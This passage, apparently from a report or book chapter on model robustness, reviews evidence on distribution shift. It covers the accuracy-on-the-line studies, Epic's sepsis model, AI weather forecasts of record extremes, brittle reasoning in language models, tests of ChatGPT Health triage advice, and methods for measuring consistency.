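The theory of distribution shift limits how much worse a model can become in new conditions but does not predict how it will actually do. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured this directly. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested them both on data like their training data and on data from a shifted source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually lay close to a straight line. In these results, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit:

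| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Small photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
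| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The pretrained models had first learned from a larger and more varied collection of photographs.

A model on the line can still do much worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues explained the pattern with a simplified mathematical model, in which

*Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ s × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)*

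Here *Φ⁻¹* converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and *s* depends on the shift. If *s* is 0.7, a model with 95 percent accuracy on familiar data gets about 87.5 percent on the shifted data, and one with 99 percent gets about 95 percent. The second model is still more accurate, but its error rate has risen from 1 percent to about 5 percent.

To predict that second figure, engineers need to know the line, and finding it normally requires correct answers for examples from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate the line from how often models agree. Where accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer lie on a similar line, and engineers can measure these rates without knowing the correct answers. Like other methods that use unlabelled data, this method would miss a change in the correct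 answers, as in the red-light example.

In a medical task, high accuracy on familiar data did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of tissue and tested them on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. The hospitals stained and photographed their tissue differently. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging ten training runs of each design did not remove this spread, although artificially varying the training images reduced it.

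Even simple random noise can weaken the linear relation between scores on familiar data and scores on shifted data. When the researchers added noise with the same statistical pattern as the photographs, R² was 0.93, but it fell to 0.44 when the noise was unrelated to the photographs' structure. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relation can also reverse, so that models with better familiar scores do worse on shifted data. This can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A model can fit the wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features, and this does little harm to accuracy until those features change.

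The best-fitting lines also come from sets of models that range from poor to excellent, which makes a trend easier to see. When a developer is choosing between a few models with nearly equal scores, which one does best in unfamiliar conditions depends on the scatter around the line, and D'Amour and colleagues found large differences between such models in stress tests. Accuracy in familiar conditions is therefore good evidence for choosing between models whose scores are far apart, but weak evidence about the error rate after a particular shift, because developers cannot tell in advance whether the results will resemble those for the satellite images or those for the tissue images.

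### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a widely used model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that studies have associated each hour of delay in treatment with a 4 percent increase in mortality. The first version of the model used the same fixed weights in every hospital.

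In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 percent of all stays.

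Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Some of this spread may come from differences in study methods, since researchers can define sepsis differently and can score either each patient or each of the many predictions made during a stay. The pattern extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies of five Epic models and found that they performed worse in practice than Epic had reported, and that their performance varied widely.

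In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that is trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but local training removes much of the difference between training and deployment data, so the result is not evidence that a model with fixed weights would perform as well at a new hospital. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false. The study recommended that every hospital validate the model locally before relying on it.

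### Storms missing from the training data

In medicine, it is hard to distinguish a change in patients from a change in how hospitals record them. Weather forecasting allows a clearer test because researchers can check forecasts within days and can retrain a model after removing chosen events from its training data. They can also compare the retrained model with physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture and are not limited to the range of past weather.

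AI weather models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A typical model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that such models now match or beat physics-based ones on most overall scores.

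Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) from weaker ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger storms have lower central air pressure, so they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-category scale.

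A model might also do worse because it had less data. To rule this out, the researchers made a control set of the same size by keeping all the strong storms and removing other moments at random. They trained five copies of the model on each dataset, with different random starting weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The models trained on strong storms forecast the storms' growth fairly well, although they tended to underestimate their strength. The models trained without strong storms barely forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 mph in a day, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast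 was unreliable.

Models trained with strong storms in their data and models trained without them were about equally accurate on global weather, on weak storms and on the paths of strong storms. A developer who looked only at these usual scores would have had no reason to prefer either kind of model.

When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, however, the models learned from strong storms in other oceans. Models trained without strong storms in the North Atlantic still forecast that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and the same was true of the western Pacific. Many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hectopascals. The forecasts were generally less accurate than those of the fully trained models, but about as good for three of the 13 western Pacific storms.

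The dataset without strong tropical storms still contained many winter storms at higher latitudes with pressures below 988 hectopascals. These did not help the model predict strong tropical storms, probably because temperature differences between air masses drive winter storms, while tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm.

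This test was severe because the models were trained on no storms above Category 2 but had to forecast Category 5 storms. In practice, though, a record-breaking storm may exceed its predecessors only slightly. Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of event. They expect the result to apply to newer models because these learn in a similar way, but they have not shown this.

### New combinations and new extremes

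The difference between the two experiments is easier to see in a simpler case. Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is its speed squared divided by 12.5, with speed in metres per second. An engineer who doesn't know this rule measures 8 metres at a speed of 10 and 32 metres at 20, and draws a straight line between them. Within that range the line is never wrong by more than 2 metres, so it passes any test there that tolerates an error of that size. At a speed of 30, it predicts 56 metres, but the car needs 72.

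Interpolation means estimating between known cases, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. With one input, it is easy to tell them apart. A weather model has many thousands of inputs, so nearly every new situation is a combination that does not appear in the known cases, even if each individual value does.

According to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought 60 millimetres of rain to the area around the city in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres, little more than half as much. Winds as strong and air as moist had each occurred there before, but not together in a way that carried so much moisture northwards. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33.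 ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

The researchers considered two explanations for this success. The models might have extrapolated from weaker rain around Dubai, or they might have learned from equally heavy rain in similar storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. They trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours, and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The resulting model still forecast the winds and pressure correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 millimetres.

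This is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learns in one place to forecast in another. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data not only withheld heavy rain but also taught the model that the storms that cause it produce little rain. Removing the heavy storms and training from scratch, as in the hurricane experiment, would have tested extrapolation more fairly, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

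A model can forecast an extreme event badly even when its training data included a similar one. Sun and colleagues also examined five storms with about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The training data contained a similar storm with 126 millimetres, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60. This is partly because the error measure used in training penalises a forecast twice for putting heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, once where the rain was forecast and once where it fell. Training therefore favours blurred forecasts with lower peaks.

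### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified the heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month and each grid cell on land outside Antarctica. They then searched later years for values that broke those records. In 2020 they found 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can count many times in neighbouring cells.

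Over the whole year, most of the AI weather models tested beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. For record-breaking weather, however, ECMWF's model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, objected that this compares two different kinds of forecast. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes them towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees and the record is 38. The model would forecast the average,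 37, which is not a record, even though a record has a 50 percent chance. One run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, so it would forecast a record about half the time.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested two of Google's AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI models' errors in the probability of record heat were 24 and 21 percent lower, respectively, by a standard score. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

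A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to between 9 and 16 percent, so many of its misses came from a bias that forecasters can remove. The AI models still gave better probabilities after this correction. The ranking became inconsistent when the researchers used ERA5 as the reference instead of ECMWF's operational analysis. The two datasets disagree on many individual records. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the AI models, but by a smaller margin.

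The reply covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. Forecasting a local record may not require much extrapolation. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in southern Spain, so a model could probably forecast it from what it learned there. Neither study tested only events stronger than any similar event anywhere in the world. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing AI ensembles as well.

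Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. The evidence for this conclusion was narrow and included the study by Zhang and colleagues. For extremes within the range of the training data, Messori's group found that AI models are mostly better at forecasting temperatures and the paths of tropical cyclones. Results for heavy rain were mixed, and physics-based models tended to be better at estimating the intensity of events.

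### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in 2025, and the model's results seem at first to contradict the FourCastNet experiment. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, found that the model beat all other computer guidance on track and intensity over the 2025 Atlantic season. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) cites a preliminary analysis of 13 storms, in which the model's five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model.

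One of these storms was Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, forecasters relied largely on the DeepMind model to predict this strength when Melissa was still a Category 1 with 80 mph winds.

The model continued to do well in 2026. A DeepMind paper published in Nature in August found that the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle, as KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reported.

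In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared DeepMind's FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position in about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But its peak winds were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble's were more accurate. This seems to conflict with Franklin's result on intensity, perhaps because Chalumeau and colleagues took the winds from global weather maps with a coarse grid, while Franklin scored the hurricane guidance itself.

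These successes do not contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because the DeepMind model's training data included strong storms. About five to seven storms a year reach Category 5 worldwide, or more than 200 in four decades. *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (Norcross, 2026) called Melissa about as strong a hurricane as the Atlantic will ever see, but typhoons in the western Pacific reach similar strength. Melissa was therefore extreme for its region but within the range of the model's training data. Predicting a storm's path also tests extrapolation less than predicting its strength, because the path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

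The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told KJZZ that he does not know why the model gets the right answers. Two good seasons are strong evidence that it will forecast similar storms well, but much weaker evidence about a storm stronger than any on record, because the model would have no comparable example from any ocean.

### Designing a hold-out test

Testers can look for such failures before a model is in use by keeping the kind of case they are worried about out of training, then testing the model on it. To learn how a model trained on tissue images does at new hospitals, for example, the developer has to keep all the images from some hospitals out of the training set. If the developer splits the images at random instead, images from every hospital end up in both the training set and the test set, and the score shows only how the model does at hospitals whose images it was trained on.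 Developers can withhold whole cities in the same way for a driving model, or later years if conditions change over time.

A developer with data from ten hospitals can train ten versions of the model, each leaving out a different hospital's data, and test each version on the hospital left out. The results should stay separate, because an average could hide a high error rate at one hospital.

The number of hospitals also limits what the developer can claim, no matter how many patients each one has. If the model passes at all ten, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail at no more than 26 percent of hospitals, because a model with that failure rate would still pass at all ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound holds only if the ten are a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model.

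Testing for extremes takes more care. Sun and colleagues also had to remove the moments just before each strong storm, because part of the training used later moments as targets. They needed the control set and several copies of each model, and they had to train each copy from scratch because a finished model would already have learned from the storms they wanted to withhold. Training one copy took about a week on four processors, so all 25 took roughly 700 processor-days, and newer models take far more computation to train. For a large pretrained model, a tester may not know which extremes were in the training data.

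A tester also has to decide whether a hazard from one place counts as familiar in another. Removing one ocean's strong storms from the training data tests whether a weather model can apply what it learned from strong storms elsewhere (translocation). Removing all strong storms tests whether it can predict storms stronger than any in its training data (extrapolation), and FourCastNet did much better on the first test. Similarly, a driving model that passes a test in a new city may have already encountered every hazard there somewhere else. The result is useful if the model will work in similar cities, but it does not show how the model would handle deeper flood water or thicker fog than it has ever encountered.

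Developers often train the final model on all the data, including the cases they withheld earlier. This usually improves the model but leaves no unfamiliar cases to test it on. They then have to assume that the final version generalises at least as well as the versions they tested. That assumption is uncertain because retrained copies of a model can behave very differently in unfamiliar conditions.

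No hold-out test can include an event that nobody has recorded. Testers can use a physics-based model to simulate storms stronger than any on record, but the results then depend on that model's accuracy in conditions where nobody has been able to check it. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI forecasts side by side. The National Hurricane Center already combines both kinds, so its forecasters can notice when the two differ.

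## Whether reasoning in current language models is still brittle

Researchers call a language model's reasoning brittle when the model solves a problem but fails a variant with an irrelevant difference, such as another name, another layout or an extra fact that doesn't affect the answer. In ISO's terms, that difference is the triggering condition. New hospitals and stronger storms, by contrast, differ from the training data in ways that could reasonably make a model less accurate. People can describe one situation in so many ways that testers will never try most of the wordings a language model receives in use.

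### The kiwi problem

In one arithmetic word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average doesn't change the answer, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this problem in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study of 25 language models. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets that needed the same reasoning but had different names and numbers.

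Scores varied from set to set, by more than 12 percentage points for one model. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. Most models did better on the original problems than on the typical new set. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had ended up in the training data, so the models may have partly reproduced answers from it.

The researchers also made problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24, and with a 25 percent discount on bills over $10 it costs $18. Accuracy fell as the researchers added clauses. The longer problems are harder, so this drop is not brittleness in the strict sense.

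Irrelevant clauses like the one about small kiwis are better evidence. Adding them lowered the scores of all the models tested, by more than 65 percent for the worst affected. Several models did no better when the prompt began with eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The kiwi error fits this hypothesis. Most numbers in a school problem are needed for the answer, so using every number usually works. But GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the study, lost almost no accuracy when only names and numbers changed, so the evidence for a general inability to reason logically was mixed even in 2024.

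Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did better on altered problems than models that answer directly, but still made many errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 reworked versions of familiar puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60 percent of them, compared with 30 percent for GPT-4o, which answers directly.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

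*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four puzzles, chosen because their difficulty can be controlled and models were less likely to have memorised them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

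The researchers ran reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 times on each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. The accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although most were far below their 64,000-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word). They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt gave them the complete solution procedure.

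A larger puzzle takes more work, so failing it does not by itself show that reasoning is brittle. But the procedure is the same for five disks as for eight, and a person who had mastered it would mainly need more time and care with eight.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. First, some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the models scored zero for not solving these puzzles. Second, the answers to the largest Hanoi puzzles were too long. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the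 models nearly always got it right. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing it shows that a model knows the procedure but not that it can carry out the moves.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. They replied that most of the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. The objection about length explains only the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles, because accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Lawsen first calculated a limit of six or seven disks by assuming that a model writes out the full list of moves at every step. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen argued that they stop early by choice. But stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move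 typically came around move 40 of 255.

A small, constant error rate could also look like a collapse. A model that gets 1 percent of its moves wrong would finish the five-disk puzzle 73 percent of the time but the eight-disk puzzle only 8 percent of the time. But with a constant error rate, the first error should come at about the same point for every puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so its error rate was apparently not constant.

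Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of its answers would not be a problem. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

The results on River Crossing changed completely when the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they all repeat the same simple routine. A boat for three allows no such routine. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is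 for a model.

Impossible puzzles and output limits explain part of the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported. The rest was a real failure, since models of that time made mistakes when carrying out long procedures they could describe correctly. But these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models are far more capable.

### Famous problems and simple questions

AI has since contributed to work on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a report that the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, has been formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. These results rule out a general inability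 to reason.

Successes in mathematics are much weaker evidence of consistency than of ability, because a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts and needs only one that passes the check. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain will probably act on the first answer. The open question in late 2026 is therefore how consistently a model gives the right answer to a problem it can solve.

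Kelly and colleagues at Google designed a test to measure how brittle models' reasoning is. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them several times.

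The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. With several tries allowed, all five scored 100 percent, so the questions were within their abilities. When the researchers required a right answer every time, across repeats and variants, the five averaged 86 percent, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Among all 18 models, the score with several tries exceeded this stricter score by 8 to 80 percentage points.

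Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time, so the lower score does not show that any particular variant was especially hard. The questions were also chosen to be difficult. Each family was based on a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and the same models would probably make fewer errors on randomly selected easy questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

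Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from misreading the picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found an even larger weakness in tasks such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 9 of 85 tasks (11 percent), while three people averaged 96 percent. Newer models have since been released, but the result is consistent with the errors Kelly and colleagues found. If a model misreads a picture, a second sensor or a sharper image may help more than checking its reasoning.

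Longer tasks leave more room for inconsistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar software, with five runs per model on each task. Of the 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on all five runs and 14 earned nothing on any run. Full credit is hard to earn, so this reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as inconsistency. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead on eight of these and GPT-6 Astra on six, so a developer could not tell from the overall ranking which model would do better on a particular task.

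### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

Medical triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Irrelevant details should not affect this decision, and an error can be fatal. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). At the time, the service ran on a version of GPT-5 mini that reasons before answering.

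The 60 cases came from 30 clinical scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers wrote 16 variants of every case, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had given a misleading opinion of the symptoms. For each of the 960 variants, the model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had set the correct levels in advance.

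ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 responses about clear emergencies, which means that it recommended less urgent care than the doctors. It told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses cover only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood:

| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Under-triaged, with test results |
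|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The 52 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for emergencies in general. In a separate test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that it recognises textbook emergencies but has trouble when the danger depends on how an illness will develop. In one asthma case, its response included an early sign of failing breathing, followed by an argument that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

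A closer parallel to the kiwi problem involved a patient with suicidal thoughts. When the case included only the patient's own account, ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, it showed the banner in none of the 16.

In borderline cases, misleading opinions from friends or relatives, such as "it's nothing serious", raised the share of changed recommendations from 3 to 13 percent, although nearly all of the changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the sample was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

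### How realistic the triage test was

Ramaswamy and colleagues required the model to pick a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information. People who use a health chatbot do not normally ask for a letter, and they can answer the chatbot's follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these constraints affected the result.

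In one experiment, five models received the same description of an asthma attack 25 times in each of two formats. When the models answered in their own words, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 of 25 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it all 25 times. The medical facts were the same in both formats, so the behaviour of the three models that changed their answers is brittle.

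The pattern changed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original 60 cases. They tested six models, and a doctor checked the versions rewritten in the style of a patient's message:

| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable advice | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

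Free text now looked worst, partly because of the scoring. In every free-text answer counted as under-triage, the model recommended same-day care, which is less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately but more urgent than waiting 48 hours. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care if some further sign was present. The model could find out whether the sign was present in a real conversation, but not in a single-message test.

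Even doctors disagreed about the right level. In a sample of 15 difficult answers, a doctor's own choice fell within the supposedly correct range only six times. The replication shows that 52 percent should not be treated as a stable failure rate for this kind of model. It did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so it cannot establish that the service was safe.

The order of the answer options can matter too. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found that a small open model was less accurate when questions were multiple choice than when it answered in free text. Shuffling which letter stood for which answer removed the gap, so part of the model's error came from the lettering rather than the medical content. Multiple choice can also make models look better than they are. The same paper cites an experiment in which models outscored doctors on questions about fictional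 medicine, which could only be answered from superficial cues.

Models may rarely have to answer with a single letter in a chat, but software often needs a fixed category. A clinic that uses a model to sort incoming messages would probably have it choose from a list, much as in the test. Engineers should therefore test the model in the format that the finished system will use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues replied that real patients can answer follow-up questions. Written cases cannot settle this disagreement, but testers can base them on real cases. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a way to do this using records from Germany's medical on-call service.

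Under-triage rates for other models vary widely. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In 50 high-risk responses from each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of AI triage tools in use, found under-triage rates from 2 to 17 percent and no reports of serious harm caused by the tools.

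People are inconsistent too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency as the physicians for 53 percent of children, while the older ChatGPT 4o did so for 76 percent. To determine whether a chatbot adds risk, an analyst has to compare its advice with the advice patients would otherwise get.

### Measuring consistency

An analyst can measure brittleness by writing several variants of each case, all with the same correct answer, and running the model several times on each. The variants might change a name, the order of the facts or the form of the answer, or add an irrelevant detail. Repeated runs are necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Turning off this randomness makes the answers more repeatable but does not make the model less sensitive to wording.

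Good variants are hard to write because rewording a case can change its meaning. A doctor who checked the 60 patient-style messages for Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that eight had changed the content or urgency of the case, and these had to be replaced. Without this check, the analyst might have counted a correct response to a real difference as an error.

The test also needs variants that should change the answer. If Oliver gives five kiwis away, the correct answer is 185. A model that had merely learned to ignore extra clauses would get the question about small kiwis right and this one wrong.

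An average score hides how the errors are distributed. Suppose an analyst has 100 cases with four variants each and runs each variant five times, for a total of 2,000 answers. Two models each get 60 answers wrong, so both average 97 percent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 97% | 97% |
| Cases right every time | 40 | 97 |
| Cases wrong every time | 0 | 3 |
| Lowest score on any case | 95% | 0% |

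Model A makes one error in each of 60 cases. Asking it five times and taking the most common answer would remove all of these errors. Model B gets the same three cases wrong every time, so asking again doesn't help, but the analyst can find out what those cases have in common and keep similar ones away from the model. Model B has a larger share of cases that are right every time, but Model A has a better score on its worst case, so analysts need both figures as well as the average.

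Consistency scores are comparable only if the tests use the same number of variants and runs. A model that is right 97 percent of the time with independent errors would get 16 answers in a row right 61 percent of the time, but 100 in a row only 5 percent of the time. Extra runs of the same case add little evidence about new cases, because errors across those runs are correlated.

### Errors over a chain of steps

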